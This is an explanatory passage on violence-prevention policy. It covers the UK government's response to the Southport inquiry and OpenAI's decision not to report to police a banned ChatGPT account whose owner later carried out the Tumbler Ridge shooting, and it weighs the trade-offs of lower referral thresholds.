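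In the Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026), ministers agreed with all 67 recommendations. Some of the most important only leave questions to the second phase, such as which agency should take charge of dangerous young people, and its report is due in spring 2027. Since the attack, officials have required senior approval before Prevent closes a case, to catch risk that builds up over repeat referrals. This might have helped in the Southport case, though a senior officer with the same incomplete file might also have closed it.

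### Warnings from AI companies

Some plotters now confide in a chatbot before they tell anyone they know. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. According to the German broadcaster DW, she then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that about 25 other people were injured.

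OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who banned it for breaking the rules. They did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" that would meet the company's threshold for a referral.

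The decision may have been contentious inside OpenAI. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI also argued that referring people too often could distress young users if officers turned up unannounced.

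That concern is reasonable for a company with hundreds of millions of users. But requiring a threat to be imminent is badly suited to attacks that take months to prepare. The shooting came eight months after the ban, so a reviewer in June could have been right that nothing was imminent, even though the user went on to kill. Hall's proposed offence would let British police arrest a plotter before an attack was imminent.

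O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible. A conversation may now justify a referral even if the user does not mention a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. Under the new rules OpenAI would have reported the account. The company had started refining its criteria several months before the letter, but the police did not hear about the account until after the shooting.

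A lower threshold for reporting accounts to the police sweeps in more harmless people. Suppose a company's reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year that contain violent talk, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule the company reports 100 accounts, including three of the ten. Under a looser rule it reports 1,500, including eight. The strict rule sends police to 32 harmless people for each attacker. The looser rule finds five more attackers, but police visit about 280 more harmless people for each additional attacker found. The company could reasonably accept this if officers made a quiet call to the family, and refuse it if they would arrive with guns.

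OpenAI also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. The attacker had opened a second account, which the company discovered only after the police released her name. The ban alone did little to stop her from using the service and may have warned her to be more careful.

Nobody can be sure that a referral would have saved anyone. Lancashire Police took home a boy who was carrying a knife and had said he wanted to stab someone. A message about disturbing chats would have been weaker evidence, unless officers could combine it with what they already knew about the person.

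OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, but British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. In September the province sued the company in California. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Niki Sharma, accused OpenAI of withholding the chats from the government. *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that she also asked Ottawa to change the criminal law to make AI companies accountable.

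*OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the company has also asked a court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents. Outsiders would need such records, both for this account and for those the company chose not to report, to judge whether its reviewers missed an obvious warning or faced thousands that looked the same.
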